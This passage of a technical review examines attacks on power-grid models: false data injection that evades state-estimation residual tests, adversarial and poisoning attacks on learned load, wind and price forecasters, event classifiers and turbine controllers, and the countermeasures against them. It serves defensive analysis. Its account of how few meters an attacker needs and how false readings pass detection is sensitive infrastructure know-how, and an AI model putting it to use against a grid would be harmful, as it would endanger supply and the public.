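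NERC gives the concern about delay some official support. Its list of security risks includes "regulatory lag", the possibility that uncertainty about the rules will deter utilities from adopting technology that would improve their defences. In its hypothetical example, a large utility cancels a cloud-based security tool while waiting for guidance on the CIP standards, and an attacker goes unnoticed in a company's networks for more than 200 days. But this risk comes from late or unclear rules rather than burdensome ones, so a clear testing requirement, issued early, might even help. NERC also ranked it last of the 22 risks it fully assessed.

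Another passage in the roadmap fits the argument better. NERC says that improving security "does not mean layering new compliance requirements indiscriminately" and acknowledges that the industry has finite resources. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a possible new "100-series" of CIP standards that would run alongside the current ones and give utilities more flexibility with cloud and third-party systems. The proposal suggests that NERC takes seriously the complaint that its current rules are a poor fit for some newer technology.

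Even so, little public evidence supports the whole argument. The argument combines claims about AI's benefits with a separate concern about uncertain rules, but these don't by themselves show that requiring adversarial testing would make the grid less reliable. Utilities and vendors may well make that case, but a documented example of a useful grid model delayed by such a test would be stronger evidence than general warnings. PJM's abandoned model of power exchanges with its neighbours offers some support, since a testing requirement would have added to work that PJM already lacked the staff to do.

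### How the views fit together

All four views could shape the rules for the same forecaster. The utility would first secure its weather feeds so that an attacker could realistically alter only five of the 25 temperatures. The vendor would then search for the worst error that five false temperatures could cause. The limit on disagreement with the backup forecast would guard against whatever the search missed, including the possibility that the utility was wrong about which temperatures an attacker could alter. To reduce the burden, the utility could require a full search only after major changes to the model, and skip it for models that never influence dispatch.

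Each measure makes the others easier. Good security leaves fewer attacks to test, and testing shows how tightly the model's authority needs to be limited. Xie wants both stress tests and fallbacks, and CISA recommends basic security, adversarial evaluation and human oversight in the same document.

The views conflict mainly over what to pay for first. A small utility with unencrypted SCADA links, whose only learned model is a purchased load forecaster, would probably gain more from encrypting the links than from searching for the forecaster's worst case. A large grid operator with good network security and a five-minute forecast feeding dispatch could easily gain more from the search. Some of the disagreement may come from people having different utilities in mind.

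### Where the views part

One dispute is whether attacks on grid models would work under realistic conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024) says that some evasion attacks need only black-box query access, which makes them "a more practical and immediate threat". NERC gave attacks on AI tools a likelihood score of 2.25 out of 5 and ranked them 21st of its 22 risks.

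These assessments conflict less than they seem to. NERC describes the risk in terms of poisoned training data and early adopters of AI, so its ranking is little evidence about evasion. Query access is also harder to get for a grid model than for a public website. An outsider can't normally submit inputs to a forecasting model inside a control centre, and anyone who could would already have got past much of the utility's security.

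The ranking is also not very precise. NERC says that its scores are better read as high, medium or low than as exact positions. It also considered an industry survey, which ranked attacks on AI tools 18th. Buchanan (2026) reports in *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation, that 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks on the list, so respondents may not have thought very hard about how they ordered the lower-ranked risks.

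Views also differ on how much to expect from defences. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* concludes that "no single solution fits all purposes", and researchers are still proposing new defences, such as the multi-agent defence for energy forecasting in *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026). A regulator can reasonably demand that models pass a test if good defences exist, but without them a strict pass mark would effectively ban many models. Testing would still be useful, because a utility could limit the authority of a model that fails, but the protection would then come from that limit rather than from the model.

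Whether present rules already cover a model depends on where it runs and where its data come from. NERC's standards apply to groups of computer assets, called BES Cyber Systems, and rate them as low, medium or high impact according to the harm that their failure or misuse could do. A model that runs on a high-impact system is protected by that system's access controls. But the American Public Power Association quotes Soo Jin Kim, a vice president of NERC, as saying that a growing portion of operational technology "resides outside medium- and high-impact CIP standards coverage". A company that supplies weather data may be even further outside that coverage. And rules that protect the computer running a model may not require anyone to check how the model responds to false data.

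The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether people and fallbacks can catch what a test misses. CISA relies heavily on human oversight but also warns that operators may come to depend on AI, lose the skills they need to work without it, and miss critical information when the AI misses it. Problems can also escalate before operators notice them, according to CISA. Xie adds that operators who distrust a model too much may ignore good advice. In either case, an operator needs some independent reason to doubt a plausible number. A backup forecaster that uses the same false temperatures will probably produce a similar forecast, which may make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

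## False data injection against state estimation

Control rooms already have one automatic check for readings that look plausible but may be wrong. The state estimator takes in more readings than it needs, and bad-data detection uses the surplus to find readings that are inconsistent with the rest. Engineers designed this check to catch broken meters and garbled messages. Since 2009, researchers have argued about how well it detects an attacker who falsifies several readings at once.

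### The estimate and the residual test

The estimator starts from a model of what each meter should read:

$$z_i = h_i(x) + e_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, and $m$ is the number of meters. The state $x$ is a list of $n$ unknown numbers, usually the size of the voltage at each bus and its phase angle (the timing of its wave relative to a reference bus). These numbers determine the power flow on every line. The function $h_i$ gives the value a perfect meter would show if the state were $x$, based on physics and the utility's model of its network. The error $e_i$ is random, and engineers usually assume it is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

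Weighted least squares chooses the state that fits the readings best:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The estimate $\hat{x}$ is the value of $x$ that minimizes the sum. Dividing each squared miss by $\sigma_i^2$ gives precise meters more influence. A miss of 3 MW adds 9 to the sum if the meter's standard deviation is 1 MW, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3 MW.

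The residual $r_i = z_i - h_i(\hat{x})$ is the gap between a reading and the value that the estimate implies for it. The test adds up the squared residuals with the same weights and flags bad data if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} > \tau$$

If the only errors are random, $J$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom, which is the number of surplus readings. The utility picks the false alarm rate it will tolerate, and the distribution then gives $\tau$.

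Suppose three meters measure the same flow, each with a standard deviation of 1 MW, and they read 100, 101 and 130 MW. The only unknown is the flow, so $n = 1$ and $h_i(x) = x$. The weights are equal, so the estimate is the average, 110.3 MW. The residuals are −10.3, −9.3 and 19.7 MW, and their squares sum to about 581. With two surplus readings and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 9.21, so the test flags bad data.

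The software must still identify the bad reading. A common method removes the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected spread, here the 130, and estimates again. The other two readings give an estimate of 100.5 MW and a sum of 0.5, well under the threshold of 6.63 for one surplus reading. With only two meters, reading 100 and 130, the test would flag the disagreement but could not show which meter was wrong. With a single meter, the estimate would equal the reading, so the test could never flag an error.

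### Readings that agree with each other

The formula for $J$ does not include the true flow, so the test only checks whether measurements agree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that falsified readings can pass if they agree. The estimator then settles on a wrong state, and the residuals do not reveal the error. Engineers already knew that several related errors could make the test unreliable and had developed more elaborate methods for such cases, but those methods also depend on bad readings leaving large residuals.

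The result depends on strong assumptions. The attacker knows the network's layout and the electrical characteristics of its lines, and can change some meter readings before the estimator uses them. The estimator uses a simplified linear model of the grid. Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on five standard IEEE networks with between 9 and 300 buses.

An attacker who controlled four meters at the weakest point of any network could cause some undetected error in the state estimate. On the largest network, which has 1,122 meters, putting a specific error into one chosen part of the state took ten meters in most cases. So few meters are enough because each bus connects to only a few others, so each part of the state affects only a few readings.

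In a longer journal version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) estimate that an attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise would need 30% to 70% of all the meters for a reasonable chance of success, or roughly 340 to 790 meters on the largest network. People often quote the figure of four meters without the assumption that the attacker knows where the weakest point is and can reach it.

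The 2009 report warned of "catastrophic impacts", but the 2011 journal article says that practical constraints strictly limit such attacks and that they "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". Maintenance and equipment failures often change the network's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. But the article also shows that an attacker who can't make the readings agree perfectly may still hide a limited error within the test's tolerance for noise.

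### From the linear model to control-room software

Engineers call the linear model the "DC" model, although it describes an ordinary alternating-current grid. It treats all voltages as equal in magnitude and ignores reactive power (the part that flows back and forth without delivering energy), so the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends. The full AC model includes voltage differences and reactive power, but its equations are nonlinear, and the estimator's iterative solution sometimes fails to converge.

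It was therefore unclear whether false readings that agree in the linear model would also pass a nonlinear estimator. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using real control-room software and a simulated 27-bus network. When they changed a single reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW, but above 30 MW it detected and removed the bad reading. When they changed seven readings at five substations together, using only the linear model to choose the values, an error of 150 MW on a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW passed without an alarm.

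The estimator failed to converge at the next step, 200 MW. An operator would at least notice that failure, and NERC's outage records suggest that operators usually cope when a tool stops working. The 150 MW error also had a visible effect, raising the number of contingency analysis warnings from 2 to 27. An operator might have suspected bad data because of the extra warnings, or might have believed them and made unnecessary changes to a healthy grid.

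This experiment is good evidence that nonlinearity alone doesn't protect an estimator, but it covers only one software package and one small network. Teixeira and colleagues edited the readings directly in the software's database and assumed the attacker had fairly detailed knowledge of the network. They say an attacker with those resources could most likely do something more damaging.

### How much an attacker has to know

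For the AC model, *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) says that an attacker who knows the operators' estimated state can avoid detection, but that this estimate is difficult to obtain in practice. The experiment with real software suggests that this difficulty offers less protection than the paper implies, because false readings that ignored the grid's current state still passed, within limits. An attacker may need exact knowledge to guarantee that the residuals don't change, but can avoid detection as long as they stay below the threshold.

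In more recent work, the attacker uses old measurements instead of knowledge of the network. The readings of a working grid obey its physical laws, so a long enough record of them contains indirect information about its layout and lines. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum an attacker must know, under the linear model, to be able to produce every possible undetected change. That minimum is the set of relationships among the flows around closed loops of lines. The attacker doesn't need the complete map or the characteristics of any line outside a loop. Keeping the network diagram secret therefore protects a utility less than one might expect.

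In tests on a 118-bus network with 10% measurement noise, their method recovered about 91% of this structure from measurements alone, compared with 84% to 87% for four older methods. However, it used flow readings from every line. For the AC model, the method also needed the map, and they describe doing the same from measurements alone as an open problem.

That problem concerns all undetected changes, and an attacker may need only a few. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trained a model on simulated AC measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without details of the particular network. They set the residual test to give false alarms on 5% of genuine data. About 95% of their falsified data passed, so the test was hardly better than chance at telling them from genuine readings. They argue that any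 residual-based test has this limit, because physically consistent false data are as close to the set of possible measurements as real data are.

Xiao and Weng's attacker did worse with less information or access. The pass rate fell as they cut the historical record from 1,440 sets of readings to 144. On a 14-bus network, it also fell as they reduced the number of meters the attacker controlled, at first gradually and then sharply. In real networks, maintenance also changes the layout, which makes old records less useful.

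Much of this literature makes unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's access. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) criticises studies that place a sensor at every bus and let the attacker alter all of them, because operators with limited budgets measure only selected buses and an outsider rarely gains control of every channel. The estimator still receives the readings that the attacker can't alter, and the false readings have to agree with them.

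False readings generated by a machine learning model can also be too consistent with one another. Real meter readings contain unpredictable random errors, which a model trained to reproduce past readings tends to smooth out. In the example with three meters, a sum of squared residuals close to zero would be unremarkable once but suspicious if it persisted all day. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, added a lower threshold to the residual test to flag unusually small values of $J$ as well. For three kinds of learned attack, the modified test detected up to 99% of attacks, while the ordinary test detected at most 5%. The change adds little computation because the estimator already computes $J$. But they did not test attackers who know about the lower threshold and adapt to it, and attacks whose residuals look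 like those of genuine data would probably pass both thresholds.

### Physical and economic effects

A wrong state estimate causes physical harm only if it changes what an operator or an automatic control does. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) says that "estimation errors immediately propagate into network control and economic dispatch". The errors do reach those calculations, but they may not change the resulting dispatch.

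Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested these attacks on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid laid out across Texas. Earlier studies had found that false data could make dispatch overload a line, but they represented dispatch with a simple calculation that left out many of its limits. Chu and colleagues ran the sequence that control rooms use, in which contingency analysis adds limits so that the grid can survive the loss of any one component (the "N-1" of the title). Attacks designed around the simple calculation caused no overloads, even at peak demand. In the example they describe, the false data did not affect any limit that was constraining dispatch, so the instructions to power plants stayed the same.

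They then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the grid operator's software, rules and data, which they admit may be unrealistic. Even this attacker could not overload a line while the rest of the grid was intact. The attacker could overload eight of the 25 lines and transformers that were already close to their limits in some simulated failure, but only if one particular other component failed. Most of the overloads were under 10%, which leaves time to act before the equipment overheats. One of the attacks required control of measurements at more than 800 buses.

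Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage is extremely hard to cause this way. The evidence is strong for a grid with as much spare capacity as their example, where the most heavily loaded component was at only 77% of its limit before the attack. A grid with several lines near their limits might be easier to damage.

The successful attacks also left the grid vulnerable to a single failure while the operator's screen showed that it could survive any one. Chu and colleagues point out that line failures are rare, and that an attacker would still have to cause or wait for the one that leads to the overload. Line failures are more common during storms, which is also when operators depend most on the grid's ability to survive them.

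An attacker could make money from false data without overloading any equipment. In many electricity markets each bus has its own price, and prices on either side of a line diverge when the line reaches its limit. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, argues that someone who falsified flow readings could change where the market operator sees congestion and so shift prices in favour of bids already made. The evidence for this is thinner, because Mohammad's demonstration used a detection algorithm on a microcontroller, not the software of a working market, and the Texas results suggest that many false estimates would leave dispatch, and probably prices, unchanged. The attacker would also need a trading position that pays off at the right moment, and that position would leave a record for investigators.

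### Classical countermeasures

The older defences make it harder to falsify enough readings at once. One is to protect selected meters, for example by encrypting and authenticating their messages. A utility doesn't have to protect every meter, because each genuine reading limits what the false ones can be. Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many readings an attacker would have to alter together to change each reading in their network undetected. The number was three or four for about a third of the readings, and between six and ten for another third. Some readings were impossible to change undetected. A utility can run this calculation on its own network and spend its money where the number is lowest.

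The calculation depends on an accurate network model and an accurate list of protected meters. If maintenance takes a line out of service or a protected meter fails, the result may change. Encryption can't correct a reading that was false before it was encrypted. Li and colleagues add that protecting or withholding readings helps only if it denies the attacker enough independent information about the network's loops, so some expensive protection could make almost no difference.

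Another defence is to add phasor measurement units, which give the state estimator independent, precisely timed measurements to compare with its SCADA readings. Before 2009, researchers had already proposed placing these units where the estimator had no surplus readings, so that the residual test could detect errors there. Liu and colleagues replied that an attacker who can also alter the new measurements could make all the measurements consistent again. The units help most if their data travel to the control centre by a separate route, with separate credentials. If they share a substation's network with the SCADA equipment, one intrusion may reach both. The units also need an accurate external time signal, and a utility has to buy, install and maintain them.

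Redundancy from additional ordinary meters works well against random failures but less well against an attacker. When Teixeira and colleagues repeated their calculation with every possible measurement in place, an attacker had to alter more readings but could still change, undetected, every reading that had been vulnerable before. The number of meters can also overstate security, because a substation's readings usually pass through a single remote terminal unit. In their experiment, an attacker needed access to only five such units to alter seven readings. If one unit relays all three meters in the 100, 101 and 130 MW example, comparing the readings can reveal a broken sensor, but an attacker who controls the unit can alter all three to agree.

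Operators can also watch for sudden, implausible changes in the estimated demand at individual buses, as Chu and colleagues suggest. They also suggest lowering the limits of vulnerable lines in the dispatch software to leave a margin for false data. The lower limits would work even if nobody detected the attack, but they would make power more expensive even when there is no attack. Researchers have also proposed using machine learning to detect false data.

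### Why this matters for machine learning

Many grid models learn from the state estimator's output. Developers often train learned state estimators on the conventional estimator's past results, and demand records for individual buses may come from the same source, since an EMS can calculate bus loads from the estimated state. Developers may treat these records as the truth after using the residual test to clean them. The test removes readings from broken meters, but false data that are consistent with each other will pass and stay in the training set. False data injection can therefore poison a model even if the attacker only meant to mislead an operator at the time.

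The harm to the model depends on what it predicts and how long the attack lasted. The attacks that Chu and colleagues studied shifted apparent demand between buses without changing the total. They would therefore corrupt the training data for a forecaster of demand at a single bus, but not for a forecaster of the system's total demand.

Suppose such a forecaster trains on two years of hourly records, and the bus's recorded load was 10% too high for one week. That week is about 1% of the data, so it raises the average load by about 0.1%. If the utility retrains the model on the last eight weeks alone, the same error raises the average by 1.25%. Rapid retraining helps a model keep up with new solar panels or data centres, but it also makes the model easier to poison.

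False estimates can immediately mislead a trained model that uses them as inputs. Comparing a learned estimator with the conventional one would not reliably reveal the false estimates, because both estimators receive the same falsified readings.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, suggest that machine learning could also make false data harder to spot. If forecasts and dispatch based on machine learning keep changing how the grid operates, a small falsification may look like another legitimate change. This is plausible, but they use it to motivate their research and do not measure the effect.

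A more immediate concern is exposure of the training data, because utilities increasingly process their measurements on outside analytics platforms, as Xiao and Weng point out. Their simulated attacker needed a long record of measurements instead of a network map. A utility that sends years of SCADA data to a forecasting vendor should protect the data as carefully as its network map.

A robustness test should limit errors in the estimator's output differently from errors in the weather readings in the earlier example. If each estimated value could be wrong by a few percent independently of the others, most of the resulting states would contradict the meters. The tester should instead consider false states that an attacker could create by altering the meters they could realistically reach, and that would pass the residual test. The utility can also keep the raw readings and some separately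 collected measurements, such as billing meter records, to check later whether the states it used for training were real.

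## Published attacks on forecasting, fault detection and other learned models

Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) attacked two small neural networks in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first work on the question. One of the networks predicted the energy use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle from data such as temperature settings and occupancy. The attacker had the training data but not the network, so they trained a substitute and found inputs that misled it. The same inputs misled the original. Changing the temperature inputs by an average of 1.9% and the occupancy figures by 12.4% raised the forecast's average error from 5.3% to 55.4%.

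The other network sorted voltage signals into normal ones and three types of disturbance, and classified 97.5% of its test signals correctly. It is unclear how far the attack lowered that figure. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that the network misclassified over 70% of the altered signals, but they report in their results that it classified 67.5% correctly.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked forecasts of Switzerland's national electricity demand, which matters much more to a grid operator than one building's energy use. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly demand and on weather forecasts for the main Swiss cities. The average error was about 1.6% on unaltered data and between 9% and 13% when an attacker shifted the temperatures by up to 4°F (2.2°C). The attacker did not know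 the networks' settings, but either had the training data or could submit inputs and see the forecasts.

A simulated operator then used the forecasts to decide which of seven power plants to start. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the operator started too few plants and had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 of the 70 test days, depending on the attack method. The seven plants had enough capacity to meet demand, since together they could produce 11,900 MW and demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

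The experiment traced the effects of false temperatures through to a loss of supply, but its simulated operator was poorly prepared. The operator's reserve was 3% of forecast demand, or less than 300 MW, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The operator also could not start another plant during the day or import power from a neighbouring country. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the running plants could not increase their output fast enough, which suggests that they might have struggled even with good forecasts. The results table does not include unaltered forecasts, so it does not show how many of these problems the attack caused.

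A companion paper on the Swiss data, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), reports that changing the temperature by only 1°F (about half a degree Celsius) moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, which is at least 5% of national demand. A utility could measure its own model's sensitivity to temperature as a quick first test, because a model that responds much more strongly than real demand ever has is probably easy to mislead.

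### Why grid data differ from images

The 2018 attacks adapted methods from image recognition, where an attack succeeds if the model picks the wrong label and a person notices nothing. False grid measurements must also be consistent with physical laws to get past existing detectors. Weather inputs are less constrained, since the temperature in Zurich doesn't determine the temperature in Basel, and they usually come from outside companies. Both facts help explain why studies of load forecasting so often alter the weather data.

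Grid sensors also overlap. If a large generator fails, the frequency falls across the whole connected grid, and dozens of instruments record the drop. An attacker who controls three of them may mislead a model that weights those three heavily, but an operator can still check the rest.

The harm from a wrong forecast or fault alarm depends on what dispatch or a relay does next, whereas in most image tests researchers count the wrong label itself as the harm. In the Swiss simulation, forecasts that were too high mostly raised costs, while those that were too low caused shortages. A false reading at a relay is harder to correct, because the relay can disconnect a healthy line before anyone sees the reading.

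### Load forecasting in 2025 and 2026

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) covers the hours after a blackout, when a local network restarts in stages. The plan for each stage relies on a forecast of how much demand will return. The study used a standard 123-bus test network split into four microgrids (small sections that can run on their own). When an attacker altered the weather inputs to the forecasts for seven buses, three of the four microgrids failed at some stage.

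In the worst case, the forecast put one microgrid's load at 2,822 kW when the actual load was 2,844 kW. The local power sources could not increase their output fast enough to supply the extra 22 kW, so the stage failed. When the attacker changed only four weather values, 81% of that microgrid's load stayed off.

But 22 kW is 0.8% of the load, about half the Swiss forecasters' ordinary error, and forecasts for a few streets are usually less accurate than forecasts for a country. Ordinary forecasting errors could probably have stopped the same restoration. In the previous stage, the microgrid had coped with an error of 21 kW because its power sources still had room to adjust. The result is better evidence that the plan had too little margin than that the forecaster was unusually easy to attack. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more generating capacity in reserve during restoration, which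 would help against both ordinary errors and those caused by an attack.

Some newer forecasters build on large models already trained on other data, so they need little data from the utility itself. *Detect, Repair and Audit* reports attacks on two of them, TimesFM and TimeLLM (which adapts a language model to forecasting). The attacker can submit inputs but not see inside the models. The paper measures the attacks' effect as a relative squared error. By the usual definition, 0 means the attack changed nothing, and 1 means the altered forecast is as far from the original as a flat line at the average would be. Extensive prior training evidently did not make these models robust. Under the milder of two attacks, TimesFM scored 0.52 and 0.66 on two sets of demand data, and TimeLLM scored 1.19 and 0.83.

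However, the attacks changed the inputs so much that a fairly simple check might have caught them. The altered inputs scored about 2.5 on the same scale, so they were further from the true demand history than a flat line would have been. On a third dataset, the inputs scored over 500,000, probably because some customers' use hardly varied and the formula divides by that variation. That score is a poor measure of how badly the forecast would mislead an operator.

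### Wind, solar and weather forecasts

Two types of wind power forecasting model differed greatly in their vulnerability to attack. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tested two neural networks. One forecasts the output of single wind farms from a series of predicted wind speeds, and the other forecasts output for all of Germany from weather maps. They scored each from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), based on how much accuracy it lost and how close its forecast came to the one the attacker wanted. The wind-farm model scored above 0.78 against every attack, but the national model scored below 0.10 unless its training had included attacks.

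A map contains far more numbers than a short series of wind speeds, so an attacker can combine many tiny changes that all shift the forecast in the same direction. This may explain part of the difference, although the two networks also have different designs. The national model matters more to a grid operator, since Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021. But the score cannot be converted into megawatts, so it does not show whether normal reserves would cover the error.

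Heinrich and colleagues also point out that an attacker who maximises the error may produce a forecast so absurd that someone notices. They therefore included attacks that keep the forecast within chosen limits or make it follow a chosen pattern. A tester who looks only for the largest error could miss a smaller one that is more dangerous because operators would believe it.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, summarise other work on renewables. One group found that attacks could cause large errors in solar forecasts. Another used false solar and wind forecasts in calculations of how to run a grid and found high costs and possible instability. A third found that wind forecasting models were especially vulnerable at high wind speeds, when a given percentage error usually represents the most power.

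Load and wind forecasts both depend on weather forecasts, which increasingly come from learned models. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacked such models using real weather data. The attack could steer the forecast for a particular place towards a chosen outcome, with inputs that stayed close to the originals. This makes it more plausible that a false weather forecast could enter a load forecast through a supplier's model, but the paper did not test the effect on load forecasts.

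### State estimation, events and faults

There is less public evidence about learned state estimators. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, describe an earlier study in which both evasion and poisoning attacks made a learned estimator fail. A utility could still apply the conventional residual test to such an estimator's output, which would reveal a model that had misread good data but not false readings that agree with each other.

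Some models classify a planned operating state as safe or unsafe, for instance by whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) examines one such model for a 14-bus test network. It identifies a few states near the boundary between safe and unsafe where changing the inputs by 1% or less wrongly flipped a "safe" classification. A flip is an error only if the grid's true condition stays the same, since even a perfect classifier's output changes at the boundary. An operator can reduce this risk by treating states close to the boundary as unsafe, but this means running the grid more cautiously.

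In their own experiment, Bahwal and colleagues attacked models that identify events on a grid. They simulated 1,500 sudden disconnections of either a generator or a large block of demand on a synthetic 500-bus network laid out across South Carolina. They trained two kinds of classifier to tell these events apart using data from 95 phasor measurement units. When an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier altered the data from only two or three units, the classifier's score fell from nearly perfect to close to 0%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the classifier was consistently mistaking one type of event for the other.

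An operator who mistook a generator failure for a loss of demand might reduce generation just when the grid needed more. A simple rule that checks the grid's frequency would probably expose the false classification, because frequency falls when a generator fails and rises when demand disconnects, and more than 90 unaltered units would still show the direction of the change.

The attack was also much less effective when the attacker had past data from the same grid but did not know which classifier the operator used. Against one classifier, altering more units did not reliably strengthen the attack. Logistic regression, the simpler model, was more vulnerable than gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses. Regulators and utilities often prefer simple models because they are easier to explain and test, but this result suggests simple models are not necessarily harder to attack.

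*Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) shows that altered data can mislead a neural network that diagnoses why grid events occurred, and may also get past bad-data detectors. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues tested how well models for protective relays identify and locate faults when sensor data are missing, noisy or degraded, with no attacker involved. Such tests are a useful minimum, since a model that fails when one sensor stops reporting would presumably also fail if an attacker controlled that sensor.

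### Learned control and flexible demand

When a learned model controls equipment directly, false data can change what the equipment does without misleading a person. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) covers controllers that turn some turbines slightly away from the wind, so that the slower air behind them misses the turbines downwind. With the worst sensor errors an attacker could choose, a controller trained with ordinary noise produced 39% less power than a farm without this steering. A controller trained against a simulated attacker still produced 7.9% more than the farm without steering.

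Switching off the steering would have limited the first controller's loss to the few percent that steering normally gains. Losses from this use of machine learning are therefore fairly easy to limit, provided that someone notices the problem. The test used a small farm, and losses on a large one could be quite different.

Kortmann and Cramer studied flexible demand, in which factories shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. They trained a neural network to forecast German day-ahead prices and used its forecasts to schedule four industrial processes, including aluminium smelting, in November 2024. The attacker knew everything about the network and altered its inputs, such as the wind and solar forecasts. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, all four processes kept more than 90% of their savings from shifting production.

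One version of the attack pushed the price forecast as far from the original as it could, while another tried to make the day's high prices look low and its low prices look high. The first version changed the forecast two to three times as much but cost the factories much less. Suppose a factory expects a price of €40 at noon and €90 in the evening. If an attacker adds €50 to both, the forecast is badly wrong but the factory still runs at noon. If the attacker swaps the two prices, the average forecast stays the same but the factory runs in the evening, when electricity is most expensive.

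The smelter normally saved €305,000 in the month. The hard-to-notice version of the second attack cost it €16,800, or about 6% of those savings. Changes five times as large cost it €401,500, more than its normal savings, but Kortmann and Cramer expect a person to notice changes of that size. They also found that the attacks did more harm in winter than in summer, when solar power gives prices a regular daily pattern that is harder to reverse.

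The factories bear these losses rather than the grid. If many large consumers used the same price forecast, an attacker might shift all their demand into an evening hour when supply was already tight. The study does not test this scenario, which would probably matter more to a grid operator than one smelter's electricity bill.

### What poisoning studies add

Far fewer studies concern poisoning. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) surveyed 34 papers and identified only two on attacks meant to ruin a model by indiscriminately corrupting its training data. One concerned models that detect electricity theft, and the other concerned models that detect false data injection.

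*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests load forecasting with a standard linear regression and past demand records, some of which a simulated attacker has raised by a set percentage. A forecaster trained on such records tends to predict too much demand. The simulated attacker picks the records at random, so the test probably understates what a careful attacker could do. Someone who raised or lowered only the records from very hot days could distort the forecast for the next heat wave while hardly affecting the annual average.

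Evasion requires access to the inputs each time the attacker wants a wrong output. Poisoning may require access only once, because the error stays in the model until the utility cleans the records and retrains the model. Poisoning can also be harder to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. If the attacker has altered the test records in the same way, the forecasts will match the false records and the model will look accurate.

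### Comparing the studies

The table covers the studies that report a measurable effect. Their results are hard to rank because the studies use different units for both the changes and the harm.

| Study | Task and test system | Attacker's access | Change to the inputs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2018) | Energy use of one simulated building | Training data, not the model | Temperatures 1.9% and occupancy 12.4%, on average | Error rose from 5.3% to 55.4% |
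| Chen and colleagues (2019) | Swiss national demand; seven simulated plants, no network | Training data, or queries | Up to 4°F | Error rose from about 1.6% to 9–13%; customers cut off on 27–31% of days |
| *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) | Safe or unsafe states; 14-bus network | Full knowledge | Up to 1% | A few "safe" classifications flipped |
| Heinrich and colleagues (2023) | Wind output of single farms and of Germany | Full knowledge | Small changes within a fixed limit | Robustness above 0.78 (farms) and below 0.10 (Germany), out of 1 |
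| Bahwal and colleagues (2024) | Loss of generation or demand; synthetic 500-bus network | Full knowledge | Two or three of 95 sensors | Classifier's score fell to nearly 0% |
| Chao and colleagues (2025) | Restoration after a blackout; 123-bus network | Full knowledge, or queries | As few as four weather values | Three of four microgrids failed at some stage |
| *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) | Steering of turbines on a small farm | Control of sensor readings | Worst-case sensor errors | 39% less power than with no steering |
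| Kortmann and Cramer (2026) | German power prices; four industrial processes | Full knowledge | About a tenth of a standard deviation | Over 90% of savings kept |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) | Demand forecasts from large pretrained models | Queries | Relative squared error of about 2.5 on two datasets | Forecasts moved by 0.52 to 1.19 on the same scale |

Five of the nine studies measure an attack's effect on the model's output but not the consequences of acting on that output. This is a serious gap, because the other four show that the size of an error does not reliably indicate the harm it causes. A badly wrong price forecast can cost a factory almost nothing, while an error of 0.8% can stop a restoration that has no margin. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025) warns that attacks on fault detectors could trip breakers and cause blackouts,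 but its experiments measure model performance, and it supports the blackout claim with argument rather than simulation.

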